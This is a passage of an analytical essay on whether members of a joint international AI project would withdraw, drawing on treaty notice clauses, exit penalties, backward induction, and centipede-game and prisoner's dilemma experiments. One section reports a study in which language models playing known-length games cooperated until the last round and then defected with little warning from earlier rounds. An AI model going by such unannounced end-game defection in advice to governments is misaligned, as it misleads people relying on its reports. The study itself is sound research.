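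Sabotage would also have to hit the right target. Former partners would know where the project's data centres were, which most rivals don't. But destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere, so the leaver would lose machines and time, and its former partners would still have to use that time to finish first.

### Giving notice

Treaties often require members to give notice before leaving. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have given up nuclear weapons, lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. The drafters took the core of the clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty and added further requirements (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004).

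The NPT's three-month notice period gives the other members time to object, but the treaty doesn't say what the departing state must hand back or stop doing in the meantime. After withdrawing, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions did not end its program. Ford, writing in the *Fletcher Forum*, reports proposals to deter withdrawal that governments have not acted on. One set came from Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards work when North Korea left. He thought states could be discouraged from withdrawing, even though it was impossible to deny them a right that the treaty explicitly grants.

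MIRI's draft is much stricter. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which it must remove its large AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, while the other parties watch. It remains subject to sabotage even after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. They also mention stronger options left out of the draft, such as chip licences that several countries must keep renewing.

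The running example shows why a member's access during the notice period matters. Suppose a member gives three months' notice with nine months of work left. If it keeps its access until the last day, it leaves with six months of work left and a 61% chance of finishing alone. Its exit gain is 35.7, more than the penalty of 30, so it leaves. The notice requirement doesn't reduce that gain, because the member can announce its departure three months before the date it wants to leave.

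Now suppose the project cuts off a departing member's access on the day it gives notice, and the member can do no work of its own during the three-month notice period. The member knows only what the project knew with nine months to go, so its chance of finishing alone is at most 47% and its exit gain is at most 22.2. The penalty is now enough to deter it. Its actual chance would be lower, because its partners would have worked for three months while it could not. If the notice period were longer than the work remaining, the partners would finish before the member could start working alone.

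The length of notice needed depends on how fast AI progresses. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts of the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The median estimates run from 9 to 18 months, so 12 months' notice would cover most or all of that period. An NPT-style notice period of three months would cover much less of it, but could still allow a withdrawing member to gain a lot. In Gan's main case, AI makes the second half of the advance in roughly the last three months, so a member that kept its access during the notice period could take half of the advance with it.

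Both forms of notice also rely on the departing state to cooperate. A government that expected to win within months would have little reason to dismantle its chips first, and it might have built a secret cluster before giving notice. But if it refused to let inspectors in during the first week, its partners would know its intentions and could respond while most of the notice period remained. They would be in a much better position if they could cut off the departing state's access themselves. To do this, a host state would need to be able to stop machines on its own soil.

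## Does a foreseeable end make members leave earlier?

In the running example, a penalty of 30 keeps every member in the project until about seven months before completion. That result assumes each member expects its partners to stay to the end, but every member can calculate when the others would do better to leave. A member that expects a partner to leave may prefer to leave first, and the others may foresee that too. Game theorists analyze such chains of expectation by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then moving back to the start.

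### A game with a doubling pot

The usual illustration is the centipede game. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced it with payoffs that rise in small steps. The version below doubles the payoffs at each move, which is closer to a project whose prize grows as it advances.

Ann and Bob have two piles of coins, one of 4 and one of 1. Ann moves first. She can end the game by taking the larger pile and leaving Bob the smaller one, or she can pass. Each pass doubles both piles and gives the other player the same choice. Bob makes the fourth and last choice. If he passes, the piles double once more and Ann gets the larger one.

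| Move | Who chooses | Ann's coins if the chooser takes | Bob's coins if the chooser takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Ann | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Bob | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | – | 64 | 16 |

At move 4, Bob gets 32 by taking and 16 by passing, so he takes. Ann can work this out at move 3, where she gets 16 by taking and would end up with 8 by passing, so she takes. At move 2, Bob gets 8 by taking and would end up with 4 by passing, so he takes. At move 1, Ann gets 4 by taking and would end up with 2 by passing, so she takes. The game ends at the first move with 4 coins for Ann and 1 for Bob, although each would have had sixteen times as much if both had always passed.

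The argument also covers players who work together over many rounds and can punish each other for cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Members of a joint project face a similar choice every month, when they decide whether to share or withhold their best results.

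If the two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they will both defect in round 100, because no later round remains in which to be punished. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, constant defection by both players is the only pair of strategies in which each remains the best reply to the other at every point the game could reach. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) point out that a threat to punish works only if it is credible. A threat to defect next round deters no one if everyone will defect then anyway.

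The economist Reinhard Selten examined threats more directly in his chain store paradox of 1978. A chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. In Rosenthal's account of the payoffs, a competitor that stays out gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If the competitor enters, the chain can accommodate it, and each gets 2, or fight it with low prices, and each gets 0.

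In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would accommodate, and the competitor enters. Fighting in the 19th town would not change that, so the 19th competitor enters as well, and so do all the others. The chain's total payoff is 40. If it could deter the first 17 competitors with its reputation for fighting and then accommodate the last three, it would get 91. Selten's intuition was that the threat might well work until late in the game, even though backward induction rules it out.

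After a departure, the remaining members are in much the same position as the chain. An embargo on the leaver would also hurt the countries that impose it. Early in the project they might accept that harm to deter others from leaving, but near completion there would be few later departures to prevent. A penalty that members must decide on after each departure is therefore least credible when the temptation to leave is greatest. The running example sets this problem aside by making the penalty of 30 certain.

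### Unravelling in the running example

Unravelling, in which an expected departure near the end causes earlier ones, can happen even when the penalty is certain. Whether it does depends on what happens to the members left behind. Suppose first that the other three keep working together, finish whenever the leaver fails, and share the 100 equally. Each can then expect (1 − q)(100/3).

| Time left when the first member leaves | Leaver's chance of finishing alone (q) | Value to the leaver (100q − 30) | Value to each member left behind |
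|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.558 | 25.8 | 14.7 |
| 8 months | 0.513 | 21.3 | 16.2 |
| 9 months | 0.472 | 17.2 | 17.6 |
| 10 months | 0.435 | 13.5 | 18.8 |
| 12 months | 0.368 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| 14 months | 0.311 | 1.1 | 23.0 |

With seven months left, a member that leaves can expect slightly more than the 25 it would get from joint completion, while its partners' prospects fall to 14.7 each. Nobody wants to be one of those partners. A member that expects a departure at seven months would do better to leave at eight and accept 21.3. Its partners can work this out too, so they would try to leave a little before eight months. The departure keeps moving back until leaving is worth no more than being left behind:

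100q − 30 = (1 − q)(100/3)

This gives q = 0.475, which the project reaches about nine months before completion. Before then, each member would rather another member left first. At the break-even point, each member expects 17.5 whether it leaves or stays, compared with 25 if all four had finished together. Their combined loss is 30, which equals the penalty.

The outcome is worse if the members left behind get nothing, which could happen if the leaver disables their machines or the remaining partners quarrel. Being left behind is then worth 0, so a member prefers to go first whenever 100q is more than 30. The first member therefore leaves earlier, about 14 months before completion. At that point it expects to gain nothing after paying the penalty, and its partners also get nothing.

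Without a penalty, some member in this harsher case would leave at the very start, as Ann takes her 4 coins, because any chance of finishing alone is better than being left with nothing. In the milder case, removing the penalty would move the departure from about 9 months before completion to about 17. The penalty of 30 therefore limits unravelling, but preventing it would require a penalty that exceeds the exit gain on every date up to completion, so that members had no first departure to anticipate.

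The effect of the penalty also depends on who receives it. Suppose the leaver pays the 30 to its former partners, 10 to each. At the original break-even point, where q is 0.55, the leaver expects 25. Each former partner also expects 25, because it receives 10 and has a 45% chance of getting a third of 100. Nobody gains by leaving earlier, so the departure stays at about seven months. In the harsher case it moves back to 11 months instead of 14. However, the leaver would have to pay even after winning, when its former partners might be unable to collect. Taking away its equity would help them less, since shares in a project that has lost the race may be worth very little.

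All of this assumes that several members could finish alone. In Forethought's plan, perhaps only the United States could, so its partners couldn't profit by leaving first. They could still protect themselves by withholding chips, staff or research results before the date they expected it to leave. The United States might foresee that and leave while it still had their help. The project would then start to unravel because the partners feared exclusion, and the timing would depend on how much they could withhold.

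### When nobody knows the end date

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. If players always think another round may follow, they always have something to lose by defecting. The continuation probability, c, is the chance that the game continues after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

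Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Continued cooperation is worth R + cR + c²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − c). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, or T + cP/(1 − c) in all. Cooperation is at least as good when

c ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above (R = 1, P = 0 and T = 1.5), a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. If defecting alone yielded four times as much as cooperating, as sole possession does in the running example, c would have to be at least 0.75, so the players would need to expect at least four rounds on average, counting the current one.

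Research projects rarely finish on a date that everyone knew in advance, so members of a joint project would have some of this protection. Suppose a member in the running example thinks the remaining work is equally likely to take three months or two years. Its exit gain would be 52.9 with three months left and −11.5 with two years left, an average of 20.7, so the penalty of 30 deters it from leaving. If a successful training run then rules out the longer estimate, the exit gain rises to 52.9 and the penalty no longer deters the member.

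In this example the members are safe only while they can't tell how close they are. The same is true of the repeated game if c falls as the end approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Becker and Cudd with observing that backward induction doesn't require a fixed last round. If the players know from the outset how c will change, and it eventually falls below the threshold and stays there, they can calculate the round in which cooperation stops being worthwhile. Both will expect defection in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

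Kavka, and later Carroll, argued that an upper limit on the number of rounds has a similar effect, as long as the players have common knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how strange the result can be with the example of a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years. He and a customer can be sure that they will do business no more than a trillion times, which in theory is enough for them to start cheating each other today. Forethought's 2045 deadline for a permanent agreement is also an upper limit, but a government seems unlikely to reason back from that date to the present.

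These calculations require each player to work out the critical round, believe that the other has worked out the same one, and believe that the other expects this of them. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible again. Cooperation can also survive in some types of game even as the chance of another round falls towards zero. For an important class of these games, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, give an exact condition on how that chance falls that determines whether anything better than one-round behaviour can survive.

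Members of a joint project would probably agree about the end date more closely than a shopkeeper and customer do, because they would read the same progress reports. If they adopted a capability index, an agreed measure of how far the project has come, each member would also know that the others had seen the same number. The index might help in setting penalties, but it would remove some of the uncertainty that keeps members from trying to leave before their partners.

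### Small doubts about the other players

Ann takes the 4 coins because she is certain that Bob would take at move 2. If she passes and he takes, she gets 2, but if he also passes, she can take 16. So passing gives her more on average if she thinks the chance that he will pass is greater than one in seven. The same threshold applies to Bob at move 2 and to Ann again at move 3.

Rosenthal thought that players should treat such choices as gambles and attach a probability to every later move, because the other player might make a mistake, not bother to analyse the whole game, or have a different idea of what is rational. In one example, Rosenthal assumes that players usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably when more is at stake. The last player gains 1 by stopping and continues only 10% of the time. That chance makes stopping slightly less attractive to the player before, who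 continues 22% of the time. The figure is about 36% one move earlier and reaches 100% before the calculation gets back to the first move, so a little doubt about the last move is enough to produce cooperation at the start.

Doubt would help a joint project too, though less as completion approaches. In the harsher case, members left behind get nothing. With a year to go, leaving is worth 6.8 after the penalty, and staying is worth 25 if everyone else stays too. A member should then stay if it thinks there is more than a 27% chance that all its partners will remain to the end. With eight months to go, leaving is worth 21.3, and the member would need to be 85% sure that they will all stay.

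Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) extend this idea in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They suppose that one player, Col, sees a small chance that the other, Row, is committed to "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying Col's previous move. Row is in fact self-interested, but can gain by acting as if committed. If Row ever defects without provocation, Col will know that Row is self-interested, and both will defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, Row would lose far more from that than the extra 0.5 gained by defecting once.

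Col also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose n rounds remain and d is the chance that Row is really committed to tit for tat. Col can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Col then loses at most 1 if Row is self-interested and gains n if Row is committed, so the expected payoff is at least dn − 1. With a 10% chance and 50 rounds left, that is at least 4, compared with 0 for mutual defection.

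For the payoffs used here, their result means that in the best equilibria nobody defects while more than 3 + 7/d rounds remain. If d is 10%, that is 73 rounds, so the players would cooperate for at least the first 927 rounds of a game of 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the game, and defection may start much later than it allows. For example, if Col were certain that Row played tit for tat, Col would have reason to defect only in the last round, but the formula would give ten.

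Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues show that similar behaviour can arise even when Col knows that Row is self-interested, if Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row keeps up the act in the hope of deceiving Col, and Col pretends to be fooled because both benefit from it.

Other kinds of doubt sustain cooperation less reliably. If each player thinks the other may enjoy cooperating with a cooperator, they may cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so. They may also defect much earlier. If only one player has this doubt, both defect throughout. This kind of doubt seems closer to that in a joint project, where governments might wonder whether a partner prefers to share the technology but would probably not suspect it of following a mechanical rule.

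The reputation argument has a more serious limitation for a joint project, which may deliver most of its value at the end, when a reputation for loyalty is worth least. A country that left and won might not need its former partners' trust again. In the repeated game, by contrast, every round is worth the same, so players who stop cooperating for the last 73 of 1,000 rounds lose about 7% of what they could have earned.

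Another explanation of late cooperation has the same weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists suppose that players ignore small gains, which can make it stable to cooperate in all but the last few rounds of a long game. But a government would not overlook the exit gain on the last day of the running example, which is 75 before the penalty, three times the value of staying.

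### Would rational members reason this way?

Experimental subjects rarely stop a centipede game at the first move, and theorists disagree about whether fully rational players would. The main argument that they would comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). Common knowledge of rationality means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that under this condition, players follow the path that backward induction predicts in any game where they move in turn and can see all earlier moves.

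The theorem assumes that players would choose rationally even at moves they know the game will never reach. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, drops that assumption for this game and requires only that the players have common knowledge, when play begins, that they will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach.

The proof starts from the last move that play could reach under that condition. If that were move 3 in the game above, where Ann chooses between 16 coins and a gamble, everyone would know that the game never reaches move 4. Bob would then know at move 2 that Ann was about to take the larger pile. He would get 4 coins by passing and 8 by taking, so passing would be irrational, and the game could not have reached move 3. The same contradiction rules out every move except the first.

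Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, doesn't dispute that such theorems follow from their premises, but he objects to the model. Ann can judge whether taking is wise only by asking what Bob would do if she passed. But if rational players always take, Bob would see her pass as evidence that she wasn't rational, and he would be foolish to ignore it when predicting her next move. He might pass in the hope that she would pass again. If Ann thinks he is likely enough to do so, she should pass. Binmore argues that a theory that leaves out Bob's reaction can't explain why it is rational for Ann to take.

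Much of the disagreement concerns the meaning of "if Bob's move were reached". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee the backward induction result, which appears to contradict Aumann. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) presents a model in which both results are true, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret that "if" differently. In Aumann's models, the players' knowledge stays the same when they consider a move that the game will not reach. Stalnaker allows them to revise their beliefs about one another when something unexpected happens.

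One way to restore backward induction is to assume common knowledge of future rationality. At each move, players then expect everyone to choose rationally from that point on, whatever has happened before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* calls this a limited and perhaps implausible way of revising beliefs. It may be acceptable after a single surprise, but it is harder to defend when players keep departing from the predicted path.

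Governments don't have common knowledge of one another's rationality, and they change at elections, so the dates of 9 and 14 months are better read as how far unravelling could go among perfectly rational members than as a forecast of when a real member would leave. Binmore's point also suggests that members could learn to trust one another by watching who passes up a chance to leave.

They would learn this only late in the project, however. When Bob passes in the centipede game, he gives up coins, so Ann has reason to revise her view of him. A member that stays in a joint project for its first several years gives up nothing, because it would not have gained by leaving. In the running example, even in the harsher case, nobody has a reason to leave until about 14 months before completion, so until then a loyal partner and a calculating one behave alike.

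## What happens in experiments where the prize grows?

People who play the centipede game for money rarely take the larger pile at once, although backward induction implies that they should. They become much more likely to take it as the last move approaches. Their choices in those later moves are the closest thing to evidence on how partners who have cooperated for years might behave in a project's final months.

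### How often players take at each move

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran Ann and Bob's game with coins worth 10 cents, so the piles began at 40 and 10 cents. They also ran a six-move version, and a four-move version with quadrupled stakes. A player could win up to $25.60 in either. The 138 subjects were students at Caltech and Pasadena City College, and none played the same opponent twice.

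According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, an online guide for economics students, 1% of first players in the six-move version took the larger pile on their first move, compared with 7% in the ordinary four-move version and 15% in the high-stakes version. The table adds McKelvey and Palfrey's results for the later moves. Each figure is the share of players reaching that move who took the larger pile.

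| Move | Four moves | Four moves, quadrupled stakes | Six moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 38% | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 67% | 21% |
| 4 | 75% | 69% | 53% |
| 5 | – | – | 73% |
| 6 | – | – | 85% |

The payoffs alone don't explain this rise. At every move before the last, a player who passes instead of taking gets half as much if the opponent then takes, and four times as much if the opponent also passes. Since these ratios stay the same, players must have thought their opponents less likely to pass as the end approached. In a joint project, the gain from leaving would rise too, so these games may understate how sharply defection would increase.

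Many players who took early were too pessimistic about their opponents. In the ordinary four-move game, a first player who passed and planned to take at move 3 could expect just over a dollar, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. Even at move 3, passing earned about $2.20 on average, compared with $1.60 for taking, because a quarter of the opponents who reached the last move passed, even though this halved their own payoff.

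Binmore suggested that players learn to trust someone who passes up a chance to take, but the table shows no sign that a short record of cooperation had this effect. The last four moves of the six-move game have the same payoffs as the high-stakes game and differ only in that both players have already passed once. If those passes had built trust, players should have taken less often than in the high-stakes game, but they took slightly more often at all four moves. This is weak evidence, because the high-stakes figures come from a single session of 20 students.

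In *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, Nagel and Tang (1998) lengthened the game to twelve moves. Each pass increased the total by about 40% instead of doubling it, so the pot grew about as much overall as in the six-move game. Sixty students at the University of Bonn played 100 rounds each against randomly chosen opponents. Both players secretly chose the move at which they would take, and the earlier choice counted.

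First players chose to take at the first move only 0.5% of the time. About 59% of their choices were move 7 or move 9, and 64% of second players' choices were move 8 or move 10. Again, taking became more common towards the end. Of the first players who had not planned to stop sooner, 28% chose move 7, 50% chose move 9 and 68% chose move 11. These players had twice as many chances to take as those in the six-move game, but they tended to stop after the prize had grown by a broadly similar amount. Dividing the last stretch of a project into more stages might therefore make little difference to when members leave.

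### Experience and higher stakes

Players who repeat the game may learn to take earlier, though the evidence is mixed. In *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, Westveld and Hoff (2010) reanalysed McKelvey and Palfrey's 281 ordinary four-move games. With each game that subjects played, the ending came an average of 0.067 moves earlier, or about 0.6 moves over a ten-game session. When they shuffled the order of the games a thousand times, no shuffled order produced as steep a decline.

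Nagel and Tang are more doubtful. When they plotted the sessions of the six-move game separately, they saw no clear movement towards immediate taking. In their own experiment, only one session in five drifted that way, and only slightly, even though subjects played 100 rounds.

Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the original 1992 experiment and found that players moved somewhat faster than before towards taking the prize at the first opportunity. They moved faster still when Cox and James raised the stakes, and also when the player who didn't take got nothing. Rapoport, Stein and colleagues found in 2003 that players also moved towards taking at the first opportunity in three-player games with unusually high stakes.

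The version in which the other player gets nothing resembles the harsher case in the running example, where rational members would leave about 14 months before completion instead of nine. Cox and James's result suggests that real people also respond to the fear of being left with nothing. A project that guaranteed its remaining members access to the weights and enough machines might therefore delay the first departure, as well as limiting the damage when it came.

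The clearest evidence on how experience affects cooperation comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel combined data from earlier experiments with data from a new one. They found that subjects learn to cooperate until some round near the end and defect from then on. As subjects replay the whole game, that round moves earlier. Cooperation therefore does unravel, but slowly, and among people who have already seen several partnerships end, whereas members of a joint project would probably go through only one.

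The two main studies of chess players, who might be expected to take earlier because they are practised at looking ahead, reached conflicting results. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's *Field Centipedes* (2009), 69% of highly ranked chess players took at the first move, and every grandmaster did. Students also played closer to the theoretical solution when they knew they were facing chess players. Levitt, List and Sadoff's *Checkmate* (2011) found that chess players almost never took at the first move. Many of the same players could use backward induction in a counting game, where two players take turns adding small numbers to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. But players who did well in the counting game were no more likely to take early in the centipede game.

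Nobody has fully explained the difference between the two studies. The students' change of behaviour suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter at least as much as skill. A government with excellent analysts could stay in the project if it expected its partners to stay, while a less sophisticated one might leave early for fear that its partners had done the calculation.

### Starting with small stakes

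A joint project naturally starts with low stakes, because a member that leaves early can take little of value with it. Economists have tested whether starting with low stakes helps people cooperate once the stakes are high.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs of subjects play a prisoner's dilemma twice, keeping the total stakes fixed but varying how they were split between the two rounds. Both their theory and their results favoured putting the larger part in the second round. Small early stakes helped subjects begin cooperating, but *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that cooperation in the high-stakes round was still low.

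Ye and colleagues got better results with a different game. In each of twelve periods, every member of a group chose whether to contribute a set amount, and contributors earned a profit only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced a high stake throughout, others jumped to it after six periods at a low stake, and a third set climbed to it in small steps. In the last period, when all the groups faced the same high stake, every member contributed in 61.1% of the gradual groups, 33.3% of the groups that jumped, and 16.7% of those that started high.

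The experimenters then mixed the subjects into new groups. Those from gradual groups were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at first, but they became less willing when their new partners did not contribute. They seem to have learned what to expect from other people in their first groups, then revised those expectations in the new ones.

This method builds confidence that others will do their part, but it does not address the temptation to leave. Players could not quit, and they could not profit from the others' contributions without contributing too. In a joint AI project, a member that copies the weights profits from everyone's work. Andreoni and Samuelson's game includes that kind of temptation, so its weaker result is probably the better guide to the end of such a project.

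### Why people pass and then stop passing

McKelvey and Palfrey's own explanation was altruism. If a few players care enough about others to pass every time, selfish players have a reason to imitate them early on and take later. The model requires only about 5% of players to be altruists and some allowance for mistakes. The explanation resembles the reputation argument of Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, except that the unusual player is generous instead of committed to tit for tat.

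Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested whether altruism explains why players pass in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996). The two piles started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pile to the larger. The total never grew, so passing didn't benefit the pair, and even an altruist had no good reason to do it. Yet more than half of the games went past the first move, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. After that, players took the larger pile at a rapidly rising rate, and all the games ended early. Altruism therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a growing prize did seem to keep people cooperating for longer.

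The three researchers then built a second model that explains the results by mistakes instead. In it, players try to earn as much as possible but sometimes choose badly, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more money. They also know that others make mistakes, so passing can be worthwhile in the hope that the opponent will pass too. This model fitted both sets of experiments. It also suggests that cooperation would be less common among governments, which have more to lose from a mistake and more people to check for one.

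Another possibility is that people reason only a few steps back from the end, so unravelling goes back only that far. In "level-k" models, a level-1 player assumes that others choose at random, a level-2 player assumes that others are at level 1, and so on. In the four-move game, a level-1 Bob takes at move 4, so a level-2 Ann takes at move 3, before he can. A level-3 Bob takes at move 2, and only a level-4 Ann takes at move 1.

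Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola designed 16 versions of the game in which these explanations predict different choices (*Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, 2016). Subjects played every version without learning what anyone else had done. In most versions, only about 10% took at the first move. Level-k reasoning explained most of the other choices for some subjects, and the model of mistakes did for others. Altruism explained very little.

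Healy reached a different conclusion in *Epistemic Experiments* by asking subjects about their preferences and beliefs. Selfish subjects passed early because they believed, correctly, that altruistic opponents would pass back. Iriberri and colleagues inferred motives from choices alone, so they could have missed some of this. A few generous players can also influence many selfish ones, which would make altruism more important than one would expect from the number of altruists.

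A related explanation is that players have limited foresight. A player who can see only a few moves ahead has no reason to worry about the end until it is a few moves away. Rampal (2022) studied a race game like the counting game above and found that a model in which players had limited foresight, and were unsure how far their opponents could see, explained the results better than a level-k model or a model of mistakes. In a joint project, a capability index could let every member see the end approaching at the same time.

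Most of these accounts imply that cooperation should fade as players gain experience, but *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) argues that learning can limit itself. In the model, players start by choosing at random and become more accurate with experience, but only while everyone's behaviour is stable enough to learn from. In a centipede game with an exponentially growing pot, a player does best to take just before the opponent would. Once players become good at this, they keep changing their timing in response to one another, which makes past experience a poor guide. Accuracy therefore stops improving before players reach the theoretical solution, and they continue to take at widely varying moves.

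Compte's predictions barely change when the game has more moves, which fits the similarity between Nagel and Tang's results and those from the six-move game. The predictions also stay the same when all payoffs rise in proportion. That fits some earlier experiments, but not Cox and James's finding that higher stakes made players take earlier. Compte also notes that players would come closer to the theoretical solution if they adjusted their behaviour more gradually.

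### Language models with a known last round

Governments may ask AI systems for advice on whether to stay in a project, so it is useful to see how these systems behave when they know which round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including several kinds of prisoner's dilemma. The instructions stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated in the ten-round games that tested cooperation.

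| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso's review of the research. Most of these models were therefore either more cooperative than people in that round or much less. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically in round 9 but completely differently in round 10, so anyone watching only the first nine rounds would have had little warning. Gemini 3 Pro also cooperated about as often in round 9 as in round 8, so its cooperation showed no sign of unravelling before it defected in round 10.

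Much of the decline between rounds 1 and 9 was a response to the opponents. The larger models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, some of which defected every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their figures are imprecise.

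Affonso suggests that the models that cooperated to the end value cooperation for its own sake, since their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. But he can't rule out that they didn't apply backward induction. The difference matters if a government relies on such a model for advice, because a model that overlooked the argument might change its advice when an official points it out.

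Cooperation also varied widely between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the overall rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Two governments that consulted different systems, or different versions of the same one, could therefore get opposite advice about the same treaty. However, the experiments did not test advice directly. The models chose between options with labels such as J and F for imaginary points, which is very different from advising a cabinet on whether to leave an alliance.

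### From students to governments

The members of a joint project would play only once, so they should behave more like first-time subjects, who tend to take the prize late, than like experienced ones. But governments decide in groups, and Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer (2004) found that three-person teams took the prize significantly earlier than individuals in the centipede game. Deliberation may similarly lead cabinets and their advisers to leave sooner than one person would.

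In several experiments, players took the prize earlier when the stakes were higher. But even the largest prizes were personal winnings, worth far less than a lasting military lead, so these experiments can't show how a government would weigh such a lead or how much it would fear losing one.

A project with several members is also more fragile than a pair, because one departure may end it. In the harsher case of the running example, a member with eight months to go would need to be 85% sure that all three partners will stay. If the partners decide independently, each would have to be about 95% likely to stay. McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects were far less dependable near the end of the ordinary four-move game, where only 35% of those who reached move 3 passed.

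The students in these experiments were anonymous, could not talk and could not punish a player who took the money. Governments in a joint project would know one another, could inspect one another's data centres and could write an exit penalty into the treaty. They would also be less certain of when the project would end. These differences should help to keep members in, although no experiment described here measures how much.

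The laboratory games also leave out any danger in winning, since a student who took the larger pile went home with more money. A government that left the joint project to finish alone might start a race that ended in catastrophe for everyone, including itself.

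## Can a shared fear of disaster keep members together?

Fear of such a catastrophe might keep members in a project even without an exit penalty. The strongest formal case for this comes from two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. Both model rival firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but neither paper covers partners who could break up.

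### When stopping pays

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Progress also creates a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. A hazard of 0.2 a year, for example, means about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

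A firm decides whether to advance a little further by comparing the hazard with the proportional gain, which is the rate at which its own profits would grow if its rival did not advance. If profits would grow by 80% a year and the hazard is 0.2, the firm is better off advancing. The hazard rises as the technology advances, and the threshold is the point where the hazard equals the gain. Beyond that point, a firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

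In one example, a firm's progress raises the value of its market by 30% a year and wins it customers worth another 50%. The firms stop when the hazard equals this combined gain. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% a year, so it reaches 0.8 after about three and a half years, when the chance that disaster has already struck is about 78%. Most of that danger comes from the competition for customers. If the firms always split the market evenly, the gain would be only 30%, they would stop after about a year, and the chance of disaster would be 22%. A joint project with fixed shares resembles the even split until a member leaves and starts competing for customers again.

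Backward induction makes players defect in the centipede game, where the last player wants to take the money, but it has the opposite effect in this race because the last active firm wants to stop. Suppose the race has reached the threshold and one of two firms has stopped. The other now risks more than it gains by going on, so it stops as well. While both are still active, each therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and follow. Ending the race is better than continuing, so neither firm goes past the threshold. The argument also works for larger groups, because the last active firm would stop, the last two know this and would stop too, and so on back to the full group.

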